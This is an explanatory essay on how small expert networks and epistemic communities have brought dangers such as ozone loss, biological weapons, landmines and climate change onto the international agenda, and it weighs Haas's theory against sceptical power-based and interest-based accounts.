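# How small expert networks have put emerging global risks on the international agenda

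## What an expert network is and what it means to set an international agenda

Several treaties on global dangers began with a small number of specialists. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined the treaty that controls those gases. Scientists and advisers also contributed to the early limits on missile defence and the ban on biological weapons, and campaigners contributed to the ban on landmines. Each effort started with a few dozen people at most, few of whom held public office or had much money. How can such a small group get nearly all the world's governments to discuss a danger, and sometimes to ban its source?

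### Experts, campaigners and interest groups

Most scholars start from a definition by the political scientist Peter Haas. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) describes an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy aim.

Suppose, for example, that a few dozen whale biologists advise governments on how many whales their fleets may catch. They share a value, that whale populations ought to last, and a causal belief, that a fleet which kills whales faster than they breed will eventually run out. When they disagree about the state of a species, they turn to sighting surveys, catch records and population models. They agree on what makes a survey or model good, which gives them a shared test of validity. Their policy aim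 is a catch limit for each species, calculated from those figures. If they shared the science but no values or policy aim, they would be a branch of zoology. Haas makes the same distinction between economists, who form a profession, and Keynesian economists, who may form an epistemic community.

An interest group wants something from policy but doesn't need a shared theory of how the world works. The whaling disputes that M. J. Peterson studied for the same collection involved biologists, whaling industry managers and environmentalists who lobbied for the whales. To tell such groups apart, Haas proposes asking what they would do if new findings undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. If surveys showed that a species' population was growing quickly under the existing catch, the biologists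 would have to drop their call for a lower limit. A whaling company would be unlikely to ask for a smaller quota because a survey found too few whales, unless it feared for its own future catches.

An *advocacy network* consists of campaign groups and their allies in several countries, held together more by a shared cause than by shared expertise. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, follows the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink in tracing such networks to shared ideals, and contrasts them with companies, which pursue their own interest, and lobbies, which have a fixed agenda. The landmine campaign was mainly an advocacy network with experts inside it. Deminers, war surgeons and lawyers supplied much of its evidence. But *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), an anniversary history from the small online outlet Global Rift, recounts that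 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines wanted a ban without exceptions, and people could join that demand without technical knowledge of mines.

Real groups are hard to sort into these categories. Haas's test depends on what people would do if the evidence turned against them, which observers rarely get to see. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, traced 638 works that cite Haas's article and found that few of them checked a real group against the four shared beliefs. Most used the term loosely, for any experts who give policy advice. Dunlop also describes a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union in which political values and nationality helped to explain the policies they preferred, so expertise alone evidently did not determine their preferences. Cross suggests treating cohesion as a matter of degree, with more cohesive communities likely to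 have more influence.

The wider term *expert network* is therefore often safer. It covers any small group whose influence rests on specialist knowledge, whether or not it meets Haas's full definition. Such a network does not have to span several countries. For example, the political scientist Emanuel Adler credits a group of American specialists with the idea behind the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

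### An agenda item, a treaty, compliance and survival

*Agenda setting* means getting governments or an international body to take a matter up formally. This is an achievement, but a limited one, because a subject can stay on the agenda for more than a decade while diplomats argue over what, if anything, to do about it. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists autonomous weapons among the subjects that occupied states in Geneva that autumn, and states had first discussed those weapons there in 2014.

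A treaty is a separate result from a place on the agenda, and it does not guarantee compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first international treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2026), the small UN office that serves it. The Soviet Union was one of the governments that keep the convention's official text, yet it ran an enormous offensive weapons programme after ratifying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The UN Security Council may investigate complaints under the convention, but any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Council has never conducted one, and it rejected a Russian request in 2022.

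The landmine treaty has had the opposite problem. Its members largely did what they had promised, and 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, by the campaign's own count in Global Rift. But Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since withdrawn, citing regional security, and Ukraine has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined over the same period, which leaves 162 countries in the treaty, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Survival therefore has to count as a fourth outcome, because a treaty can have a good record of compliance for twenty-five years and still lose members when there is a war nearby.

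The ozone agreements do well on all four. They have 198 parties, which have phased out 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. Even so, the Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American oceans and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The state of the layer in any one year is therefore a poor measure of whether governments have kept their commitments.

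Experts probably matter most near the start of this sequence. Dunlop expects them to have more influence in the early stages of policy, when a problem is new and officials are least sure what they want. A network may deserve much of the credit for getting a danger discussed, but very little credit if soldiers or manufacturers obey the rules twenty years later.

### How a matter moves through the United Nations

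Only governments can introduce a resolution at the United Nations, so a network of scientists needs a *sponsor state*, a government that adopts its proposal and puts diplomatic effort into it. The most open place to begin is the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. Its resolutions do not oblige states to change their conduct, but the Assembly can use them to request a report from the Secretary-General, call for negotiations or set up a group of experts. Any of these keeps the subject under discussion for another year.

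"Expert group" can mean two different things. One is a group of governmental experts. Governments choose its members, usually fifteen to twenty-five people, and many are diplomats who negotiate the wording of a joint report. The other is a panel of specialists appointed to write a *scientific assessment*, a formal review for governments of what is known, how certain it is, and what is not known. The ozone treaties have a standing panel of this kind. Its four current co-chairs come from Britain, the United States and Rwanda, and hundreds of scientists help to write and review its assessments, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

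Many disarmament bodies work under a *consensus rule*, which allows any participating state to block a decision. The rule keeps powerful states in the talks and makes governments more likely to keep their promises, since nobody forced them to agree. It also causes delay, as the current talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) show. Under the mandate reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group must adopt its report by consensus before a review conference or a special conference of all the parties can decide on further action. After the August 2026 session, five negotiating days remained for seven subjects, including verification. NTI's *Risky Business*, a blog of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes a stubborn dispute over trade in biological materials, in which some states want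 easier access for peaceful work and others want to keep their right to refuse a transfer. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the review conference follows in 2027.

One way for a majority to get around the consensus rule is to take a finished text to the General Assembly for a vote. Australia did this in 1996 with the treaty banning nuclear tests, after India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, the main negotiating body in Geneva. The Assembly adopted the text by a large majority, but the treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by a list of named states, and several of them, including India, have not ratified it.

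The other way is a stand-alone treaty conference, which willing governments convene themselves and run under their own rules. Talks on landmines had produced only modest limits because they needed every state to agree, and the heaviest users of mines would not. Canada then acted as sponsor state. Global Rift recounts that in October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban, and that 122 of them did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. This kind of conference produces a stronger treaty sooner, but it leaves out the states that most need persuading.

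Negotiators can also split the work between a *framework convention*, which sets aims and procedures, and a later *protocol*, which sets binding limits. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asks its parties to share research, data and observations on the ozone layer. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its amendments control nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances, and a 2016 amendment added 18 gases that warm the climate. This arrangement suits a danger that scientists do not yet fully understand, because a government can agree to study a problem well before it is ready to close factories over it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025) notes that UNEP had begun to respond to ozone loss before anyone found the hole over Antarctica.

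A general convention with protocols attached does not produce strong limits by itself. The talks that failed to ban landmines also took place under one. One difference is that if the parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot reach consensus, they may tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds majority.

### The four cases

The dates of first warning are the least precise entries in the table below, because some risks were recognized before the networks took them up. Governments had banned the use of biological weapons in war by 1925, for example. The table therefore shows when each network began to press its case.

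| Case | Network | First warning | Treaty | Date | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Atmospheric scientists, with allies among UN and American officials | 1974 | Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | 1985 and 1987 | 198 parties and a 99 per cent phase-out, by UNEP's figures |
| Nuclear arms control (missile defence) | American arms control specialists in contact with Soviet scientists | Early 1960s | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | No longer in force; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
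| Biological weapons | A few scientific advisers | 1960s | Biological Weapons Convention | 1972, in force 1975 | 189 parties, by the count of the BWC Implementation Support Unit; no system of verification |
| Landmines | An advocacy network with experts inside it | Early 1990s | Ottawa Treaty | 1997, in force 1999 | 162 parties after five withdrawals, according to ABC News |

### Three explanations

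Haas and the scholars who follow him argue that expert knowledge changes what states want. Sceptics answer that power and economic interest determine what states do, and that governments take up expert advice when it suits them. Other scholars credit campaigning and *framing*, which means presenting a problem as one kind of issue rather than another. Campaigners, for instance, presented landmines as a humanitarian issue when they had previously been treated as a military one.

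The explanations differ first on where a government's aims come from. Haas admits that the contributors to the 1992 collection were divided on this. Some assumed that leaders defer to whoever can offer credible technical advice, others that leaders accept only advice that serves ends they already have. The timing of a government's change of position helps show which view fits. If the government changed its position while its industry or army still stood to lose, knowledge or campaigning looks like the better explanation. If it did so after a cheap substitute had appeared, or after the generals had lost interest in the weapon, the sceptics' explanation is stronger.

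Sceptics and those who stress framing also disagree about what happens when a great power objects to a proposal. Sceptics expect it to fail or to become a treaty among states that had little to give up. Those who stress framing expect a ban to shame even the states outside it, and can point out that the main holdouts from the landmine treaty largely avoided using the weapon for years. Haas is closer to the sceptics here than his critics sometimes allow. He writes that the influence of experts "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally".

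Finally, in Haas's account, experts gain influence only when officials are unsure of the facts and the experts largely agree on them, as was roughly the case with ozone in the 1980s. Campaigners can succeed without that uncertainty. Nobody in the 1990s doubted that landmines maimed farmers and children, and the argument was over whether that harm outweighed the mines' military value.

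## The view that shared expert knowledge changes what states want

Haas argues that when a problem is new and technical, ministers may not know which outcome would be good for their country, and the people who explain the problem to them gain a large say in what they pursue. He therefore calls control over knowledge and information "an important dimension of power". Many other theories of international politics assume that governments know what they want, and focus on whether they have the power to get it.

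### How advice becomes a national interest

Suppose the fish catch off a country's coast falls by a third in two years. The fisheries minister has heard that the cause could be foreign trawlers, sewage or a shift in the currents. If trawlers are to blame, the country should try to keep them out. If it is sewage, the country needs treatment works, and it needs its neighbours to build them too. If the currents have shifted, it may be best to wait. The minister wants the fishing industry to survive in every case, but what the government should ask of other countries depends on the cause.

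Haas borrows his definition of uncertainty from the political scientist Alexander George. He applies the word to choices that leaders make without enough information about the situation, or without the general knowledge to judge what each option would lead to. He excludes guesses about a rival's intentions, since politicians have rules of thumb for those.

Many leaders do not notice how little they understand until a policy fails or a crisis breaks, so uncertainty does not always lead them to consult experts. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves, when newspapers report a finding. Haas thinks specialists are unusually influential at such moments because leaders cannot tell which position would win them allies or keep them in office, and their officials' standard procedures no longer fit the problem.

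The specialists then supply an interpretation. Marine biologists might tell the minister that the country needs a regional treaty on sewage, or they might only explain how sewage travels along the coast and leave the minister to work out the rest. Either way, the government forms an opinion about its neighbours' sewage that it did not have before. The experts also rule out some options as unworkable, so the minister still makes the choice, but from a shorter list.

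Haas emphasizes government and treaty jobs because the next minister may ignore the network's advice. Members who join the environment ministry, the national delegation or a treaty secretariat can repeat the advice, draft background papers and brief diplomats. The growth of government created more of these posts. According to figures Haas cites, 70 independent countries had a total of about 850 ministries in 1950, and 140 countries had 2,500 by 1975. If members of the network hold similar posts in other countries, each government receives much the same account of the problem, and their policies begin to converge.

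After that, policy persists largely out of habit. Haas mentions that in the 1970s Norway's oil ministry extended its tanker safety regulations to offshore rigs. The same inertia can protect an expert idea once an agency has adopted it, until a new crisis discredits the experts behind it. Haas expects cooperation based on such ideas to outlast the balance of power in which it began.

Haas thinks that experts may push a policy towards goals the government never intended, even when it called them in only to back a policy it had already chosen or to take the blame if that policy failed. This is plausible, but it means a researcher has to show what the policy would have been without the experts.

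Experts can change what states want without being right. Haas studies their influence and treats their agreed knowledge as what they accept for the time being. Better knowledge also does not always favour cooperation. Haas notes that in negotiations over international commodity markets, experts were coming to believe that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

### Adler's evolutionary version

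Experts produce many more ideas than governments adopt, and Haas's mechanism does not fully explain which ones survive. To account for this, Emanuel Adler treated policy ideas as subject to a kind of evolution. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas 1992) gives expert networks a part in each stage. The networks develop new policies (innovation) and spread them between countries (diffusion). They assist the political process by which governments adopt some ideas and drop others (selection), and the institutions they helped build keep the adopted ideas in use (persistence).

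Trade in services illustrates this view. When the subject first came up, governments did not speak of services as part of trade, and they thought it risky to open such markets to foreigners. Cross, summarising a study by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, describes how a loose network that included lawyers, academics, officials and journalists changed this. Its members described services as something countries trade, like steel or wheat, and argued that freer trade in them would benefit everyone. Governments came to agree and added services to the world trade talks. The network's influence then declined, but the idea survived in the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which took effect in 1995.

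The evolutionary version explains why an idea can circulate for years before anyone adopts it. Circumstances may have changed even if the idea's merits have not, as when a rise in energy prices made alternative energy look practical. But if circumstances determine which ideas succeed, experts deserve less of the credit, because states and industries help shape those circumstances. Adler and Haas partly concede this when they write that new world orders may depend on how far states "apply their power on behalf of practices" that experts helped to create.

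Adler's own main case was the missile defence treaty, where the specialists worked from theories of nuclear war that nobody could test.

### When experts should have influence

Haas and the scholars who followed him expect experts to prevail only under fairly narrow conditions. At a minimum, officials must be unsure and experts must agree. Peter Hall, who studied economic policy in Britain, adds that it helps if leaders are unhappy with what they have already tried.

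Experts can take a long time to agree. Cross gives the example of cholera, which some nineteenth-century scientists blamed on a microbe and others on foul air. Governments could not agree on international sanitary rules until the scientists had settled on a cause in the 1890s.

Haas, and Drake and Nicolaïdis, hold that a network needs to reach every leader whose consent is necessary, since one uninformed finance minister can stop a treaty that every environment minister supports. Experts are also most influential early on. Anthony Zito's study of acid rain policy in the European Union suggests that this is partly because nobody yet knows what a change will cost.

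The last condition is distance from high politics, meaning war, alliances and the other matters that heads of government keep for themselves. John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who planned the monetary order after the Second World War. Haas concludes from that study that experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". He also cites research which found that informal links between officials of different countries weakened as an issue became more prominent. If the same is true of expert networks, a network that gets a danger onto the agenda may lose control of the issue as a result.

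These limits make the theory more believable but also more modest. A sceptic could accept nearly all of it and still say that experts decide only the questions that powerful people leave to them. Ronald Krebs makes a similar argument. He allows that experts may dominate decisions on the consequences of pollution, but doubts that leaders rely on them to form their views on basic security questions.

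### Cross's revision: cohesion before science

Mai'a Davis Cross, a political scientist who has studied European diplomats and soldiers, rejects Krebs's division. She points out that expert networks are often inside governments, where access is not a problem, and that their members need not be scientists. Haas had made the second point in 1992, but most later researchers still studied scientists. Cross argues that generals, ambassadors, judges and bankers can have just as strong a claim to expertise, if other people recognise it.

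In her view, the group's cohesion as a profession matters more. She proposes assessing this by how its members are selected and trained, how often and how informally they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. A group can be weak on one of these and strong on the others.

Her best evidence comes from the European Union. The generals and admirals who represent member states on its Military Committee told her that they reach agreement easily because they have had such similar careers. When a government sends one of them rigid instructions that would break an existing consensus, he often stays away from the meeting and lets a deputy read them out. In 2005 the committee also helped write a long-term plan for European defence, which the member states accepted.

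This account describes professional loyalty prevailing over national instructions, but it comes partly from the generals' own testimony and from an organisation built to produce agreement among allies. A committee of American, Russian and Chinese generals might train as hard and meet as often without agreeing on much. Cross herself presents the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis that needs comparative research.

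She also disagrees with Haas about crises. "Uncertainty is a normal state of affairs", she writes, so a network is likely to be at work all the time, and people will usually listen to it during a crisis only if it already has an established reputation. She argues that more uncertainty does not reliably bring more influence.

Haas and Cross also explain agreement among experts differently. Haas's experts agree because they apply the same tests to the evidence, and they should stop pressing their case if the evidence turns against it. Cross expects strong social ties to help a group overcome substantive disagreements. Those ties may well make the group more persuasive, but they could also keep it united behind a mistake.

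### The Mediterranean clean-up

Haas developed the theory by studying efforts to control pollution in the Mediterranean. In the mid-1970s the states around the sea, including Israel and several of its Arab neighbours, began to negotiate over pollution with help from the UN Environment Programme. They agreed on the Mediterranean Action Plan, which combined a research programme with a framework treaty, the Barcelona Convention of 1976. The first protocols covered dumping from ships and aircraft and emergencies such as oil spills. In 1980 the states added a protocol on pollution from land (sewage, factory waste and farm chemicals), which could cost them much more.

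In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), Haas argues that governments accepted a wider and more expensive set of rules because the plan gave power to a group of experts, who then redirected their governments towards new objectives. The research programme brought these experts, mainly marine scientists and ecologists, equipment, training and regular contact with colleagues abroad. Some of them moved into the environmental agencies that governments were then setting up.

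The argument rests on a comparison between countries. Algeria's leaders at first saw pollution control as a rich country's concern that could slow their industrial growth. After ecologists from the network became established in the administration, Algeria began to support the plan and tightened its own rules, and Egypt moved in a similar direction. Governments in which the ecologists had little presence tended to sign the same agreements but do less to carry them out at home.

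Algeria is the most persuasive example, because its government acted against what it had recently said was its economic interest. But governments did not appoint ecologists at random. A government already warming to environmental policy would be more likely to hire them, and their appointment would then be a sign of the change rather than its cause. Haas's 1992 article partly answers this objection by reporting that 118 countries, far more than border the Mediterranean, set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. The existence of such an agency in Algiers or Cairo is therefore weak evidence that the government had already changed its mind, though the government's choice of staff might be stronger evidence.

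The case is also stronger evidence of expert influence on compliance and the tightening of rules than on agenda setting. Frantzi and Lovett's *Is Science the Driving Force in the Operation of Environmental Regimes?* takes the theory as an account of how the plan emerged, and treats the plan's later operation as a separate hypothesis to test. Haas's evidence arguably fits the later period better. If the plan itself gave many of the experts their standing, they can't have used that standing to start it.

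Dunlop adds that studies like this one show the most influence experts can have, and warns against judging other networks by them.

### Radiation protection

Radiation protection is a useful second test because there was no treaty and no sponsor state. Many early users of X-rays and radium, including doctors, suffered burns and cancers. In 1928 an international congress of radiologists set up the body that became the International Commission on Radiological Protection. The commission chooses its own members and has no legal authority, but governments write its recommendations into their laws, often through standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

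The commission closely fits Haas's definition. Its members share a causal belief that, for purposes of protection, cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is free of risk. Their shared value is to keep the benefits of radiation while limiting the harm. They have also kept to their subject. In 1971 they discussed taking on non-ionising radiation, such as that from radio transmitters, and decided against it.

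In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection lowered its limit on workers' radiation exposure from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20, after new studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had raised estimates of the risk. European governments adopted the lower limit. American regulators, who had access to the same studies, kept the older one for decades. The commission's knowledge evidently had great influence even though the commission had no power to enforce its limits, but that influence varied between countries.

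Other influences pushed in the same direction. Rival professional bodies challenged the commission, the public grew anxious about radiation, and the radiologists who began the work had a personal interest in avoiding radiation burns. Almost every government came to rely on the commission's advice, so this case, unlike the Mediterranean one, has no good comparison group of countries outside the network. It is therefore hard to say what governments would have done without that advice.

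### What would count against the theory

Haas proposes a demanding method. A researcher should identify a network's members, use their early writings and testimony to establish what they believed, and trace whom they advised and when. The researcher should then compare countries and organisations where the network was active with those where it was not, and look at policy before, during and after its involvement. Haas also recommends asking which realistic alternatives the network closed off.

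Several findings would count against this view. Countries without the network might change policy at the same time and in the same way as countries with it. The change might come before the experts arrived. Or the new policy might match what a ministry or an industry had long wanted and reflect no belief held only by the experts.

Some existing evidence is hard to reconcile with this view. Haas cites studies of pesticides in which the United States, Britain and Canada made different decisions based on much the same science, and he admits that such cases leave it unclear how reliably agreed knowledge predicts what states do. Dunlop's research on growth hormones in cattle found two expert networks, one in Europe and one in America, that interpreted the same evidence differently. Governments used their advice to justify opposite policies.

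Governments can also assemble expert networks to support a decision they have already taken. Dunlop's example is the committee under Jacques Delors that worked out how to create a European monetary union. Its members supplied real expertise on how to do it, but politicians had already settled the aim. In such cases, a match between expert advice and policy is very little evidence that the experts changed what governments wanted.

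Against this criticism, defenders can cite Haas's *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, which reports that by the 1990s comparative research had found "a powerful role" for shared causal ideas and expert networks in several fields. But Haas is the theory's main author, and most of the studies Cross reviews examine a single case. Dunlop prefers to judge a network by what decision makers learned from it rather than by whether a treaty followed. This is fairer to experts, who rarely control the outcome, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because decision makers can learn a great deal without changing policy.

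### Sebenius's objection about bargaining

James Sebenius, a scholar of negotiation, accepted in the same 1992 collection that expert networks could be influential but doubted that persuasion was the whole reason. As Dunlop explains his argument, a network begins with a "natural coalition" of people who already share its beliefs, which is usually too small to prevail. To form a "winning coalition", the members have to bargain with others who don't share those beliefs and may care little about the science. Their success then depends, like any other group's, on political skill and what they can offer.

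In the fishing country, the biologists might get their sewage treaty because they convinced the finance minister that sewage was killing the fish, or just as easily because a construction company lobbied for the plan to win the contracts for the treatment works. The treaty's text would be the same in both cases, including a preamble stating the biologists' beliefs.

Adler and Haas accept that experts bargain, and point out that the ecologists in the Mediterranean drew up a programme broad enough for other groups to gain from supporting it. By Haas's account, several groups of scientists joined the ecologists while sharing only some of their beliefs. On this view, knowledge still shapes the bargain, because the other parties do not know they have anything to gain until somebody has explained the problem.

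Adler and Haas also cite a distinction by Oran Young, who studies environmental agreements. Parties can look for arrangements that benefit all of them while they are still discovering what the problem is, but once they are dividing up the costs, one side's gain is another's loss. This would give experts a large part in the early bargaining and a much smaller one when the talks turn to who pays. A researcher could use the records of a negotiation to check whether the experts' proposals are kept after finance ministries join the talks.

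## The view that power and economic interest decide

Sceptics agree that experts lose influence when negotiators discuss who pays, but they think costs shape the outcome from the start. In their view, governments listen politely to advice that would hurt a major industry or weaken the army, but do not act on it.

Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, review the research on why states make lasting agreements. They separate two schools that sceptics usually combine, both of which give experts a secondary role. One stresses interests and expects states to cooperate when each stands to gain. The other stresses power and expects an agreement when a strong state wants one and can reward or punish the rest.

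### Costs, dangers and the choice of experts

Governments can often choose between experts. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes two American assessments of climate change published in 1983. The National Research Council's emphasised the uncertainties and favoured waiting, while the Environmental Protection Agency's described potentially catastrophic consequences. A White House that did not want to restrict coal and oil could cite the Council's report in good faith. This kind of choice is hard to detect from outside, because the government will quote scientists whatever it decides.

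On this view, the advice a government prefers depends on how badly the danger threatens it and what it would cost to act. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, by the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, uses these two factors to sort countries into four types.

| | Cutting pollution is cheap | Cutting pollution is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| The country suffers badly | Pusher: demands strict limits | Intermediate: wants limits but fears the bill |
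| The country suffers little | Bystander: has no strong view | Dragger: resists limits |

Scholars have used power and economic interest to explain the talks on ozone and acid rain. The acid rain talks are a clear example. Sulphur from British power stations blew across the North Sea and helped to acidify lakes in Norway and Sweden. Officials in all three countries had access to the same research, but their governments took different positions. Norway and Sweden burned little coal and pressed for limits. Britain burned a great deal, suffered less, and stayed out of the 1985 protocol that required a 30 per cent cut in sulphur emissions.

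Agreement is also easier when few people have to change what they do. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) points out that five companies in four countries dominated the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main gases that destroy ozone. By contrast, nearly every business and household in the world causes some carbon dioxide emissions.

### The failures that nobody studies

If the sceptics are right, the best-known successes of expert networks are a misleading sample. Suppose scientists agree about 100 dangers, of which 20 would be cheap to act on and 80 expensive, and governments conclude treaties on 18 of the cheap ones and 4 of the expensive ones. A researcher who studies only the 22 treaties will find that the experts agreed every time, and may infer that their agreement produced the treaties. But the experts agreed just as much about the 78 dangers that have no treaty.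 Cost predicts treaties far better, since governments acted on 90 per cent of the cheap dangers and 5 per cent of the expensive ones.

Although the numbers are invented, the bias they illustrate is real. A treaty leaves behind negotiating records, a secretariat and diplomats' memoirs, while a workshop whose advice governments ignored may leave only a volume of conference papers. The ozone, missile defence, biological weapons and landmines cases all ended in treaties, so even a careful comparison of the four cannot show how often similar networks fail. Finding that out requires looking at cases in which experts largely agreed and governments did something else.

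### Whaling

Whaling companies in the Antarctic made the first agreements among themselves to limit catches. Governments soon followed, and their efforts culminated in the whaling convention of 1946, according to *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993). The convention created the International Whaling Commission, which for years set a single Antarctic quota in "blue whale units". One blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales, so fleets had good reason to hunt the largest species first, even when those were closest to collapse.

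Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, finds that whale biologists, or cetologists, shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and that whaling industry managers had more influence before then. By the time the biologists prevailed, the fleets had killed so many whales that they had struggled to fill their quotas, and Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling. In 1974 the International Whaling Commission adopted stricter procedures, with catch limits for each whale stock. This timing fits the sceptics' view, because governments began to follow the biologists' advice when the industry had much less to lose.

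Environmentalists then gained more influence than the biologists. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend all commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had not recommended this. *Science and policy in the international whaling commission* (2019) credits better scientific advice with much of the earlier move towards conservation, but describes the later disputes as a battle over values in which members paid little attention to the more sophisticated science.

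Economic interest can help explain the 1982 moratorium even though the whaling companies lost. Most members of the commission no longer had a whaling industry, so they could vote for it at no cost to themselves. Power mattered too. Peterson considers American efforts to enforce the commission's decisions central to both the 1974 and 1982 changes. American law allowed the government to block fish imports from countries that undermined those decisions and to cut the amount they could catch in American waters.

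None of this explains why the United States wanted to protect whales. For that, Peterson looks at the contest for influence over governments. The biologists lost most of the big decisions, but they still narrowed the choices throughout, helping to rule out the heaviest hunting in the 1940s and 1950s and later the most extreme forms of protection.

### Climate: from Villach to the IPCC

Climate is a harder test for Haas's theory, because the scientists organised early, agreed on much and raised the possibility of a treaty. In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria. UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, sponsored the meeting. The scientists attended as individuals, not as government representatives. They concluded that by 2030 greenhouse gases could have the same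 effect as a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. They asked the sponsors to set up a task force and, if necessary, to start considering a global convention.

Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared these conclusions with earlier assessments and found little new science in them. A 1979 American report had given the same temperature range. The advice, however, had changed. A 1980 meeting at Villach had called for more research and judged it too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide.

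Franz gives several reasons for the change. Methane, CFCs and other gases added so much to the expected warming that participants now thought serious effects might arrive within their own lifetimes or their children's. The participants were also not acting on instructions from their governments, and the Vienna Convention on ozone, signed that March, had made another treaty look possible. Thomas Malone, an American scientist who had recently urged Congress to show "caution not panic", told the meeting that he had changed his mind and that work on a convention should begin.

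This poses a difficulty for Haas's theory. If a national panel gave cautious advice and an international panel gave bold advice on much the same evidence, a government can influence the advice it gets by choosing the panel's members.

The sponsors set up the task force in July 1986 as the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. It had six members, two from each sponsor, and no budget. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and member, told Agrawala that it had "no money and no muscle". It did not have to report to governments, or even to the governing bodies of its three sponsors. Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from an American foundation for two workshops in 1987. Participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1 degrees per decade, and Franz reports that they estimated this could mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to two-thirds.

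The network was small and had little money, but it helped to get climate change widely discussed. The Brundtland Commission, a UN inquiry into environment and development, drew its 1987 account of climate change almost entirely from the Villach findings. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto, with 341 delegates from 46 countries, called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Luck also helped, because the United States was having an unusually hot summer and the press was eager for an explanation.

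By then governments were preparing a body of their own. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had written to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, to urge action on climate. American agencies disagreed on how to respond. The Department of Energy complained that the Villach report was "not prepared by government officials". The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments involved in the science first.

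The Department of Energy, the White House and the supporters of a convention compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change. According to Agrawala, the Department of Energy got official experts, the White House got time, and the supporters of a convention got a step towards one. The United States was the largest contributor to the UN's budget, and the WMO's executive council backed the idea in mid-1987. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) held its first session in November 1988, and the advisory group faded away within two years.

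The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* attributes American support for the panel to fear that independent scientists would make more strong statements like those at Toronto. Part of this explanation cannot be right, because WMO's council had acted a year before the Toronto conference. Distrust of independent scientists is still a plausible motive, given what the Department of Energy had said about Villach.

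The IPCC's members are states, which nominate many of its scientists and approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, thinks the United States probably wanted more control over any discussion of government action. An American official chaired the working group on policy responses, and the United States reportedly used this position to argue that no further action was urgent.

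Haas largely agrees. Hannah Hughes reports in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* that he sees the panel as an attempt by governments to regain control of the scientists, designed "to keep science on a tight leash". He can therefore argue that climate was not a fair test of his theory. A sceptic would answer that governments will interfere whenever the stakes are high, so the theory can only work where the stakes are low.

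The White House accepted the panel partly to gain time, but the panel may have brought a treaty closer. Jean Ripert, who chaired the later treaty negotiations, said that its intergovernmental form had educated many officials and made them more ready to negotiate. Bolin, its first chairman, believed that developing countries would not trust an assessment unless their own scientists took part in it.

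Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required only industrialised countries to cut emissions, by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country decides on its own contribution.

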